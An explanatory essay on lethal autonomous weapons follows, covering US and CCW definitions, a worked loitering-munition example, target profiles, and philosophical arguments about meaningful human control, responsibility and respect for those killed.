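# Lethal autonomous weapons and whether commanders can train, test and trust them

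## What an autonomous weapon is and what a commander sets

Once a person activates it, a lethal autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human decision. Some have been in service for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles heading for a warship, entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). So far, armed forces have used these weapons mostly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning and better sensors to allow their use against more kinds of targets and in more kinds of places.

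Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty restricting arms that strike indiscriminately or cause needless suffering. The Group of Governmental Experts has continued the talks in Geneva since 2017. Much of the debate, there and among philosophers, lawyers and soldiers, is about whether armed forces can train, test and trust autonomous weapons as they do their other weapons. Defenders say they can, because the machine chooses only within limits that a commander has set. Critics answer that the machine still makes the choice that matters within those limits: which object or person to destroy, and when.

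### What the definitions take in

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that binds American forces, covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. The glossary defines selecting as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The wording dates from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against such weapons, noted that the only change was to drop "human" before "operator", which the department defines as a person anyway.

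The department calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to engage only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not, so a weapon ordered to hunt for that model is autonomous.

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) describes a combination of weapons and technical components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator carrying out those tasks. The Group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December, according to Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an article for West Point's Lieber Institute. Sari argued for removing the word again because people always do part of the identifying: they choose the class of target, build the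 pattern that the machine matches, and set how close a match must be. A state could therefore point to a small human contribution and claim that its weapon falls outside the definition. The word changes little in practice, because the *Rolling text* keeps a weapon within the definition even if a human operator sets the target's parameters, and the American glossary already treats identification as part of selection.

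The Group added an exclusion in 2026 that has larger effects. Under the June draft, which Sari quotes, a system falls outside the definition when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". In the United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh asked to change the wording to "a group of specific targets", which would mean that a human had picked each target in the group. "Human control should not end with defining a category of targets," its delegate said. Ireland feared that the exclusion would create a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target loses value the longer and farther the weapon operates.

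The chair kept the phrase "specific group of targets" and read his understanding of it into the record on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. He said it covers a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves, but not a category within which the system finds its own targets. He added that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its purpose or primary function. The Group adopted its report by consensus the same day, according to a later United Nations transcript.

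With that reading, the American and Geneva definitions sort familiar weapons in much the same way.

| System | What people choose beforehand | US directive | Geneva text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Where it lies | Outside the directive | Outside, in the common view; another CCW protocol governs mines |
| Missile that flies to set coordinates | The place | Not autonomous | Outside |
| Drone that homes in on an object its pilot has marked | The object | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
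| Homing missile that locks on after launch | One target or one formation | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| Phalanx and similar missile defences | The kind of threat, and when to switch on | Autonomous, with operator supervision | Inside, on the chair's reading |
| Loitering munition that searches for radars | A class of radar and an area | Autonomous | Inside |
| Decision-support software | People order every strike | Not a weapon | Outside |

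Several of these classifications are open to argument. Sari treats a mine as a device that reacts to whatever touches it and makes no choice. Yet the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), proposes to ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people, and the CCW's mine protocol uses that phrase to define a mine. In both cases, one person sets the trigger and another person's movements activate it. Missile defences are also disputed. By Sari's account, Britain maintained in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets according to its controller's parameters but does not select them by reasoning of its own. That view is hard to reconcile with the chair's reading, since a gun that picks out incoming missiles is finding its own targets within a category.

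Drones that guide themselves at the end of flight are not autonomous weapons so long as a pilot has chosen the target and the software only steers towards it. Pilots use such guidance when they expect to lose their radio link in the last seconds. If the software loses the truck the pilot marked and may pick up another instead, the drone has begun to select targets. Sari makes the same point about homing missiles, which become autonomous weapons if the seeker can acquire any member of a class within a search area.

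The same munition can thus be autonomous on one mission and not on the next, depending on its orders. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, drew that conclusion explicitly. It placed weapons on a continuum according to how precisely people specify the target's location, timing and description, and how much freedom of action the machine has. On this account, a weapon has a definite degree of autonomy only when someone activates it with its parameters assigned. The Geneva text combines the two approaches awkwardly, because it defines autonomous weapons by what they can do but then excludes some because of how they are used.

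### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers often describe the same differences by the place of a human in a "loop". With a human in the loop, somebody must approve each strike. A human on the loop can stop a strike, and a human out of the loop can neither approve nor stop one after the weapon is activated. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, calls the difference between on and out of the loop one of degree. A commander can switch off a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector, but the gun still picks its own targets and may fire before anyone understands what is happening. According to the entry, much the same is true of Phalanx and of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets.

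*Warfare* uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop. But the American directive counts a weapon that selects its own targets as autonomous even if an operator can override it, and calls such a weapon "operator-supervised".

Decision-support software, by contrast, proposes targets, and people then order the strike with another weapon. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes weapons in the same way, by who decides to fire. A system that uses machine learning to find a target and then presents it to an operator, who decides whether to fire, is not autonomous as such, though some of its functions are. A definition cannot settle whether the operator does more than press the button.

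### One engagement, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to clear a path for aircraft and has a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that can circle while it searches. It carries a radio receiver and no camera. Its order is to make one strike on an air-defence radar inside a box ten kilometres on a side, within 30 minutes of arriving. If it has not struck by then, it is to fly to empty ground and destroy itself. The crew has no radio link to it after launch.

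Before take-off, lawyers have concluded that active enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets. Engineers and intelligence staff have built a library of recorded signals from known radar types, and somebody has decided how closely a detected signal must match one in the library. The commander then sets the search area, the time limit, the limit of one strike and the condition for ending the mission without a strike.

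The munition arrives and begins to circle. In the sixth minute its receiver picks up a matching signal, but the source is outside the box, so the munition flies on. In the eleventh minute it picks up a signal from inside the box, but the match is too loose. Three minutes later two radars come on together, and both match. The software has a rule to choose the stronger signal in such cases, so the munition turns towards a radar that the enemy crew has parked behind an apartment block. The crew switches the radar off during the munition's dive, and the munition pulls up and resumes its search. In the nineteenth minute the other radar transmits again, from a field, and the munition destroys it.

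The order fixed the type of target, the area, the time and the number of strikes, but not which radar the weapon would attack, in which minute, or what would be nearby. Those depended on the signals, the software's rule and how quickly the enemy crew flipped a switch. Had the crew been slower, the warhead would have exploded behind the apartment block without breaching any limit in the order. The receiver detects only radio pulses, so it cannot register buildings or the people in them.

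The invented munition closely resembles a real one, the Harpy. The Lieber Institute article describes how this Israeli loitering munition can search a designated area for radars whose positions are unknown, compare their emissions with a stored library, dive on a match and abort if the radar falls silent. In Sari's account, which also fits the invented munition, humans decide beforehand that a category of object is a lawful target, and the weapon gathers the information, assesses the match and selects the object to attack.

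How much the order leaves open depends on what the commander already knows. If there is one radar at a known spot, an order that confines the weapon to a box 200 metres wide for five minutes comes close to specifying the target. The same kind of order specifies very little when it covers 100 square kilometres of towns and roads, with mobile radars that move every night. Puscas reports three broad means of control that have emerged from the Geneva talks and from research: limits on the weapon's own parameters, such as target type; limits on where people use it; and human interaction with it during use. The commander in the example has given up human interaction during use and has to rely on the other two.

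Even the box is only as reliable as the munition's estimates of its own position and the radar's. An enemy who jams or falsifies satellite navigation can shift the area where the munition attacks, although the commander's order has not changed.

### Target profiles, written and learned

A weapon's receiver detects pulses with certain measurements, not "an enemy radar", and the weapon treats some patterns of measurements as a target. Such a pattern, called a target profile, stands in for what the commander means to target but may not match it. Sari remarks that deciding that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether the thing a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

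Engineers can write a profile as fixed rules. For example, the receiver might measure a signal's frequency, the length of its pulses and the number of pulses per second. The library holds a lower and an upper limit for each, and the signal matches if all three measurements fall within their limits. Anyone with access to the library can see exactly which signals would match. The rule may still be a bad one, because a civilian radar whose signal falls within the limits will always match, and so will a cheap transmitter that the enemy has built as a decoy.

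A munition with a camera can instead use a learned image classifier. Its developers collect many thousands of pictures, each with a label such as radar vehicle, fuel truck, crane or bus. A training program adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the classifier until its answers agree with the labels as often as possible. For a new picture x, the classifier produces a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and the munition attacks only if s(x) ≥ t, a threshold that people choose. Raising the threshold makes the munition strike fewer wrong objects but miss more real radars. Among objects that score 0.95, the share that are radars depends on how closely the battlefield resembles the training pictures, so it may not be 95%.

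Nobody can tell in advance which pictures will pass. If most of the radar vehicles in the training set stood in muddy clearings, mud may raise a picture's score. Sari describes a fielded weapon of this broad type, the Israeli SPICE-250 guided bomb. Its target recognition system learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and compares the view from the bomb's seeker with them. He writes that it classifies objects by proxies for the legally relevant features. The legal test is whether an object serves a military purpose, while a camera records its shape, heat or colour.

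Neither definition requires a weapon to learn. A Harpy that matches targets against a stored library is an autonomous weapon, however predictable the matching is. Some engineers use the terms differently. Puscas reserves "automation" for deterministic, predictable systems and "autonomy" for less predictable ones, but grants that users cannot always see the difference. The distinction matters for testing because good results with a fixed-rule weapon are weak evidence about a learned one, even when both are called autonomous.

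Radars are also an easy case for defenders of autonomous weapons. The ICRC groups military radars with tanks and warships as military objectives by nature, which are much less likely to have become civilian objects by the time the weapon strikes. It contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus looks the same in both uses, so a target profile based on its appearance could not show which use it was in.

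### Three kinds of input

Defenders sometimes say that the machine only follows its inputs. The word covers three things, and different people control them.

The commander sets the geographic area, the time limit, the strike limit, the class of target and the conditions for stopping. Training data are the labelled pictures from which a classifier learned or, for a weapon with fixed rules, the recordings used to build its signal library. Developers mostly control these data, often years before the mission and with help from intelligence services, and a commander may never see them. Sensor data are what the receiver or camera picks up during the flight. The enemy affects much of this by switching radars off, hiding them, painting them or building decoys, and the rest depends on weather, dust and civilian activity.

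A commander can therefore get every setting right and still lose a good deal of control over the result. The US Department of Defense recognises this in its directive, which lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as causes of failure, alongside human error and faults in the code. In the invented case, the settings limit the damage, because one warhead cannot destroy two radars a kilometre apart, whatever the sensors detect, but they do much less to ensure that the strike hits the right target.

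A weapon that keeps learning during a mission would make these distinctions less clear, because its sensor data would become training data and might in time change its settings. Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, whether through real-time learning or otherwise.

### The claim in three parts

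Comparing an autonomous weapon with "other weapons" means holding it to the same law. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, contains three rules that recur throughout the dispute. Distinction requires attackers to direct strikes only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on a strike to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. In the radar case, the library is relevant to distinction, but proportionality depends on the apartment block, and the munition has no data about the block.

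The defenders' claim combines three statements that can be true or false separately. The first is that a commander limits the machine's decisions. In the example, the commander limits the area, time, target type and number, to the extent that the navigation works. People disagree about whether setting such limits amounts to making the decision, as when a general orders a bombardment without choosing where each shell falls, or only restricts what the machine can decide.

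Bounds make those decisions easier to test, because a narrow task has fewer situations to try. But restricting the weapon to an area on a map does not limit what may be inside that area, and a test covers only the situations that somebody thought to stage. Training can mean developers training a classifier on examples or officers training the crew that will launch the weapon, and neither can make up for flaws in the other. A well-drilled crew cannot tell that the training images left out snow-covered radars, and even the best classifier can do harm if an officer selects the wrong valley. Puscas adds that crews need new kinds of instruction for systems that keep learning, since a system may no longer behave as it did when they practised on it.

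The last statement, that commanders can therefore trust the weapon, assumes a lot. Test results describe the machine, but people decide under pressure, and often with little information, whether to trust it. They may leave a sound weapon unused, or they may accept its output when other evidence should make them doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. The claim requires calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. A crew that has watched fifty clean strikes on desert radars has good reason to rely on the munition in the desert, but less reason to rely on it over a town.

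## Philosophical arguments: is setting the limits the same as making the decision?

In the radar example, the commander set the limits and the munition selected which radar to destroy. Whether the commander had already decided on that strike depends more on what counts as deciding or controlling something than on how the munition works. Philosophers have argued about this since 2013, mostly in terms of "meaningful human control", the demand that humans know enough about each use of force, and have enough influence over it, to be accountable for it.

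### The case that the limits are the decision

In *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that a commander can decide everything that matters before launch. He starts from the premise that machines do not make decisions but only execute processes that turn inputs into outputs. If so, a person must have made the decision behind a strike, and the remaining question is whether that person controlled the machine well enough to be responsible for the result. For Wood, this control requires the person to understand the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and to know how to narrow the possible outcomes. He argues that a competent commander can meet both conditions before activation, and concludes that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can contact it afterwards.

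The narrowing starts with hardware. A machine carrying one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a five-mile range cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The commander then chooses a place and time and sets the targeting parameters, such as which sensors must agree and what confidence level the software must reach. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that combines radar with engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. A commander who knows this keeps it away from building sites, or sends it over farmland at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still out.

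Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood holds that control requires people only in the policy loop. Jan Maarten Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), reaches a similar view from research on how people work with machines. He points out that humans programme the target parameters of a loitering munition, just as they programme a guided missile. He therefore thinks that other writers have exaggerated the difference between choosing a class of targets and choosing a specific target.

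Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He also says that he is not recommending the use of autonomous weapons, only trying to answer the objection that nobody controls them.

### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes of Article 36, a campaign group that in 2013 called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. Moyes wanted such control "over individual attacks". Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, set out the group's three requirements. The people who plan an attack need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and the reason any specific object is suggested as a target. A human must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be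 accountable for the outcome.

In the radar case the commander acts to start the mission and can be accountable for it. But no specific target exists at launch, so nobody can have information on why that object is a target. The munition fails the test if each strike counts as an attack, and may pass if the whole half-hour mission counts as a single attack. Wood calls the narrower, strike-by-strike reading a ban in disguise. It would also forbid missile defences that few people object to, and perhaps shells that release several warheads. Some critics of autonomous weapons also reject this reading. Wood cites Heather Roff, who writes that the phrase was never an argument for direct physical control.

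A second campaign group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed stricter standards in 2014. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate about the target, and a means of calling off the attack quickly. The radar munition fails all three. Horowitz and Scharre reply that a thrown stone fails too, because nobody can call it back, and that soldiers since the catapult have lacked perfect knowledge of where their projectiles would land. Standards that would outlaw most weapons in history cannot identify what is new about autonomous ones. The reply has merit, but a stone does not search for its target. Little can change during its few seconds of flight, whereas a munition that searches for half an hour may strike a scene quite unlike the one its commander had in mind.

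Horowitz and Scharre also explain why a human in the loop may not be enough. They describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human has fired every shot without knowing at what, or why. After comparing how people use weapons on land, at sea and in the air, they name three elements of meaningful control:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
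2. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have trained with it, so that control over its use is effective.

The commander of the radar mission can satisfy the first element by launching deliberately and with a sound understanding of what the munition does. The third depends on the quality of the tests and the training. The second is harder, because the commander knows only a class of target and a map of the box. That may be enough over empty desert, but over a town the commander cannot know whether the warhead will explode beside people's homes. The same munition with the same settings would therefore pass in the desert and fail in the town, which seems the right result. So setting limits amounts to control only if the commander knows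 enough about what lies inside them.

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding theory, which Wood describes and then disputes. Its first condition, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, including plain facts such as that an object is a tank. The second, "tracing", requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person who has a proper moral understanding of them.

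Tracing can hold in the radar case, provided the commander understood that the receiver cannot detect buildings. Tracking holds only in part. The munition did respond to some of the commander's reasons, since it filtered out a signal from outside the box and another that matched too loosely. But the people in the apartment block were a strong reason not to strike, and the munition pulled up only because the radar fell silent. It would have done the same over an empty field, so it was only by luck that it did what that reason required.

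Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons will fail the tracking condition. Wood answers that we control many things that cannot track reasons. He sets his office thermostat in the morning, and it keeps that setting all day. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and the room is too cold, Wood has forgotten about his colleague, but he has not lost control of the thermostat. The example works because he could have known about the visit when he set the dial. It would be less convincing if strangers with unknown illnesses came in all afternoon and he could not touch the dial until the next day. A commander whose munition is circling over a town is closer to that position.

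Wood also says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his weapon but exercises it with criminal negligence. If so, a commander can have meaningful control and still make an indefensible decision. Elsewhere in the article, Wood makes competence and foresight conditions of control, which is a higher and more useful standard.

### Orders authorised in advance

If the relevant facts may appear only after launch, commanders can think harder about them beforehand, and *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a procedure for doing so. Devitt starts from the usual conditions for moral responsibility: a person must be free to decide, know the circumstances and be able to act on the decision. Nobody can meet these conditions during a missile attack that happens faster than a person can think, or keep meeting them through months of undersea surveillance in which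 almost nothing happens. But people can meet them in advance, and their sense of agency can last a long time, as when someone who plants a garden feels responsible for the harvest six months later. Devitt concludes that a commander could take responsibility now for what a machine will do later by signing an "advance control directive".

Her model is the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse certain treatments in case they later become unable to decide. The military version would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the expected terrain and weather, the authorised missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which function. Commanders would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would watch fast systems in slow motion and slow systems speeded up, to judge the behaviour at a human pace. If staff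 gave a commander only part of the facts, the commander would not have decided freely, just as a misled patient has not consented.

Planning of this kind might well have caught the problem in the radar case, because someone running a simulation would have placed a radar behind an apartment block. The directive could then have excluded the built-up parts of the box. But Devitt reports extensive evidence that care directives, the precedent for this approach, fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few conversations cover them in enough depth. She thinks machines may be easier to plan for, since people can restrict them to a few functions and, unlike patients, they have no wishes that could change.

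The comparison with medicine is also weak because doctors and relatives apply a care directive to the patient in front of them, whereas nobody applies the commander's limits to the situation at the target after a munition is launched. In addition, a patient consents to treatment of his or her own body, but the commander's decision endangers people in the apartment block who haven't consented.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) adopt Devitt's phrase and propose that it replace "meaningful human control". They argue that control conflicts with autonomy. An autonomous machine brings little benefit if a person has to supervise it closely, and an enemy can jam the radio link that supervision needs. They propose using mission command instead, a doctrine that many Western armies profess. A commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk,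 and subordinates work out how to achieve that result. The commander remains responsible, as in any human unit. Devitt's directive would list bounded actions for a range of scenarios, whereas Hepworth and colleagues would let the machine use its initiative within the commander's intent, and even hand parts of the mission to other machines.

They acknowledge that the doctrine fits machines imperfectly. Mutual trust, one of its main principles, does not apply to a machine, and shared understanding, intent and initiative apply only in some contexts. They illustrate the idea with an invented case of a driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes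 the detour without approval, and the commander approves when the vehicle is already partway along it.

For an ambulance this is probably good behaviour. In a strike, the equivalent would be a munition that finds no radar in its box and searches a little way outside, because the commander wanted the aircraft to get through. Hepworth and colleagues call for guardrails, and an army could make some limits absolute. But their argument relies on a machine that may relax an instruction to serve the purpose behind it, while Wood's relies on limits that always hold, so a defender of autonomous weapons cannot use both arguments about the same limit.

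### Choosing a set of strikes and choosing one of them

Critics object that limits define a set of permitted strikes without picking one. In the radar case, the set contains every possible strike on a matching signal inside the box during the half hour. The software selects one of these strikes, or none, based on the state of the battlefield as the receiver detects it. The commander approves the set and, if well briefed, the way the software selects from it, but does not know what the receiver will detect. On this objection, the commander has therefore not chosen the strike that takes place.

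Defenders can reply that whoever approves a rule approves its results. An investor who tells a broker to sell if the price falls below 50 has decided to sell, without knowing the day. Wood draws a comparison with a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier cannot direct the fragments and knows that civilians may be inside, but still controls the grenade.

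These comparisons show that a decision can leave something open, but what it leaves open may matter a great deal. Suppose a mobile radar could park at twenty places in the box, two of them next to housing, and the commander would accept a strike anywhere but those two. Under the original order, the software's rule of choosing the stronger signal may determine whether the strike is acceptable. If the commander excludes those two places, the munition still picks the radar, but only from strikes that the commander has reason to accept. Its choice then matters about as much as which of two enemy tanks a gunner hits first.

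Setting the limits can amount to making the decision if the commander has considered the strikes that the limits allow and would stand by each of them. This is easiest where the area contains few civilians and changes little. In a town, a street that was empty at launch may be full of people nineteen minutes later, and the commander would no longer accept a strike there.

Robert Sparrow, one of the best-known critics of autonomous weapons, concedes much of this in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He says it is fairly easy to tell military objects from civilian ones when fighting submarines, aircraft, artillery and air defences. He also thinks a carefully drawn "kill box" could greatly reduce the risk of wrongful attacks. But he adds that it may still be wrong to attack a military object if civilians are nearby, or if its crew has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight.

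Learned target profiles raise a further difficulty because a commander thinks of S in words, as strikes on enemy trucks, while the weapon applies a score and a threshold. Devitt describes a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That confidence may be justified in normal light with familiar objects, but in fog the software might take every vehicle for a truck, and an enemy might fool it with cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A strike on a bus in the fog would then be within the weapon's settings, even though the commander meant to allow only strikes on enemy trucks.

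Wood would have commanders learn the weapon's weaknesses and plan around them, as with the bulldozers, and require several kinds of sensor to agree. This works for weaknesses that testing has already found, such as the weapon's confusion of bulldozers with tanks. Commanders cannot keep the weapon away from objects that nobody knows it will mistake for targets, so they have to rely on error rates from testing instead of considering the strikes themselves. Better recognition would not solve every case either. Sparrow mentions decommissioned tanks that children climb on in playgrounds, which software would be correct to label "tank".

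Unpredictability can also be an advantage in war, which creates a tension for those who argue that setting the limits is making the decision. Armed forces want autonomy for situations they cannot supervise or foresee. Sparrow lists several, including submarines that must keep radio silence and air combat too fast for human reflexes. Hepworth and colleagues value initiative in a machine because it can surprise an opponent, and they do not try to predict everything the machine will do. If a strike is the commander's own decision only when the limits are narrow, widening them may make the weapon more useful but the strike less the commander's decision. Horowitz and Scharre recognise that the wish for an advantage could push armed forces towards weapons that reduce human control.

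Defenders have a partial answer, which is that a weapon can be unpredictable to the enemy but predictable to its owner in the ways that matter. A radar crew cannot tell when a munition will come or which radar it will attack, but the commander knows that it attacks only matching signals inside the set area. Schraagen adds that commanders have their own reasons to refuse a weapon that rewrites its rules, since they could not trust it to follow their rules of engagement. That gives some protection against weapons that surprise their owners, but it does not stop a commander from setting a larger area the next day because the small one contained no radars.

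### Responsible for what nobody could predict

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, Sparrow argued by elimination that autonomous weapons could leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. In his view, programmers are not responsible for what they could not foresee, and the commander is not responsible if the machine's choices do not follow from the order. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nothing would count as punishing it. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

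By 2016 Sparrow had become more cautious. He suspected that the argument depends on a richer idea of machine autonomy than most discussions assume, and he conceded that some weapons then in development had no agency and simply carried out their users' intentions. Defenders such as Hepworth and colleagues go further, saying that a chain of human decisions always leads to the launch, so there is always a chain of responsibility. People do choose, test and launch these weapons and can answer for doing so, but it is less clear that this makes anyone responsible for a particular death. On Devitt's own conditions, a person who could not have foreseen an outcome is not morally responsible for it.

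In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) argues that people can be held responsible for what such weapons do, but that using them is still unethical. He accepts the defenders' main premise that a machine cannot reflect on its basic instructions and reject them, so it stays within its operator's constraints and remains "an object of its operator's will". The machine therefore cannot bear responsibility, and humans must bear all of it. Bellaby assigns most of it to commanders and the politicians above them. Programmers bear less, though more than Sparrow gave them. The soldier who presses the launch button bears hardly any, because refusing would not change how the machine selects its targets.

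Bellaby's objection is based on how machine learning works. No programmer can write instructions for every situation in war, so developers give the machine examples and let it generalize to other cases. The further a situation is from the examples, the more likely the machine is to do something that nobody expected or could justify. Commanders and politicians would then have to accept blame, and sometimes punishment, for killings they could not control or reasonably predict.

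Bellaby and Wood describe the machine in nearly the same way, as an extension of human will, but reach opposite conclusions. They disagree about what a responsible person has to control. Wood thinks it is enough to control the weapon and the range of things it might do, while Bellaby wants control over the decision that led to the death.

Bellaby's demand is too strong as a general principle, because officers already answer for their soldiers without directing every shot. Bellaby replies that soldiers can refuse an unjustified order and are expected to. A grenade cannot refuse either, but a person has to throw it. An autonomous weapon removes that person from the place where the harm happens, which is a real difference from most of the weapons Wood compares it with.

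The difference between setting the limits and making the decision matters more when the machine extrapolates more. A weapon that matches signals to a library within fixed limits has nothing to extrapolate. Bellaby excludes Phalanx from his argument as merely automatic for much the same reason. His argument is strongest against learned classifiers in crowded, changing places. Even there, commanders who cannot foresee what a weapon will do can decline to launch it, and it is fair to blame them if they launch it anyway. But they would be to blame for recklessness, which is different from having decided to kill the victim. Commanders ordered to use the weapon may also have little freedom to decline.

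Putting a human back in the firing loop does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgement. Wood thinks decision-support software can be worse than an autonomous weapon in this respect. An analyst who sees the machine's recommendation first tends to defer to it, and ends up approving strikes that the machine has in effect worked out. Wood calls such software "will-offloading". The planner of an autonomous mission, by contrast, has to think in advance about who might be in the area, knowing there will be no second chance. He grants that good design and training can keep analysts from deferring to the software. But a tired officer can also plan an autonomous mission thoughtlessly, accepting a munition's default settings as easily as an analyst accepts a suggested target.

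### Respect for the people killed

Sparrow argues that even if a commander has considered every permitted strike and accepts responsibility for all of them, sending the machine may still be wrong because it fails to respect the people killed. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that anything we intentionally do to other people, even in war, must be aimed at them as subjects. An attacker who asks whether a person is a combatant acknowledges that this person might have had a right not to be attacked. When a machine selects the target, nobody seems to relate to the person who dies in this way.

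Sparrow then raises an objection to his own argument. A robot is a tool, and the relation may hold between the officer who releases it and the people the officer means to kill. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates rarely knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. If these weapons are compatible with respect, autonomous weapons must be wrong for some reason other than that the officer doesn't know whom they will kill, if they are wrong at all. Sparrow accepts this point but notes that many people are uneasy about mines and long-range killing too.

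Sparrow therefore turns to what using such weapons expresses. Soldiers may kill their enemies in horrible ways, but they may not mutilate the corpses, although the dead cannot suffer. Convention partly determines what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is more than a convention. In the same way, Sparrow says, public revulsion at killer robots shows that people regard sending a machine to kill as a profound insult to the value of a human life, and this shared understanding makes it one.

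Limits set by a commander do not answer this argument, because the insult lies in sending a machine at all. But the argument depends heavily on public attitudes. If people came to think of these weapons as they think of artillery, the convention would have changed, and Sparrow would need an objection that did not rest on revulsion. The argument also does not apply to a gun that shoots down an incoming missile, and it is less clear whether it applies to the radar strike, where the munition looks for a transmitter but kills the crew beside it. Sparrow nonetheless thinks the argument is strong enough to support a ban.

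### When every input agrees

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) uses a failure of his own judgement to argue for human judgement. In August 2009 he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They were twenty hours into a firefight and had climbed from seven thousand to ten thousand feet, and smoke from a burning ammunition cache was drifting along the ridge. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

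He concludes that machines may inform such decisions but should not make them, at least in close ground combat. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes. He concedes that software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. He also concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

On its own, the incident does not favour human judgement over a machine's. An experienced officer with trained observers, good communications and air support made the wrong decision because everything he knew supported it. A machine with the same inputs would probably have fired as well. Schraagen's work helps to explain the error. It draws on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "bounded rationality": people cannot take in the whole of a complex situation, so they act sensibly on a simplified model of it. If the model is wrong,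 sound reasoning can still lead to a bad decision.

Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each of three sources is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only one time in a thousand. If the same thing misleads them all, such as friendly troops moving through smoke, they may all be wrong one time in ten. Wood's weapon with several sensors has the same weakness. Devitt warns that an enemy could plant false information in several kinds of data at once.

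Wood starts from nearly the same premise as Ramos, that AI does not judge, but draws the opposite conclusion. If machines cannot judge, people must, but not necessarily at the moment of firing. Ramos needs the further premise that the facts requiring judgement are not available earlier. His other examples support this better than the incident does. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and nobody writing an order that morning could know which. The premise is much less plausible for a radar in a desert, and Ramos's concession about uncluttered places suggests that he would agree.

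Ramos also needs to show that people on the spot judge such scenes better than machines would. He says that AI "structurally cannot" replace what a human does in close combat, but that is a claim about what machines will be able to do, and one mistaken order in 2009 cannot settle it. Sparrow describes the opposing view of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks machines could one day distinguish targets better than soldiers do because they feel no fear or anger and can take greater risks to be sure of a target. Sparrow answers that nobody can excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that others kill three. That is a fair answer about negligence, but for honest mistakes like Ramos's, a lower error rate is a good reason to prefer the soldier or machine that achieves it.

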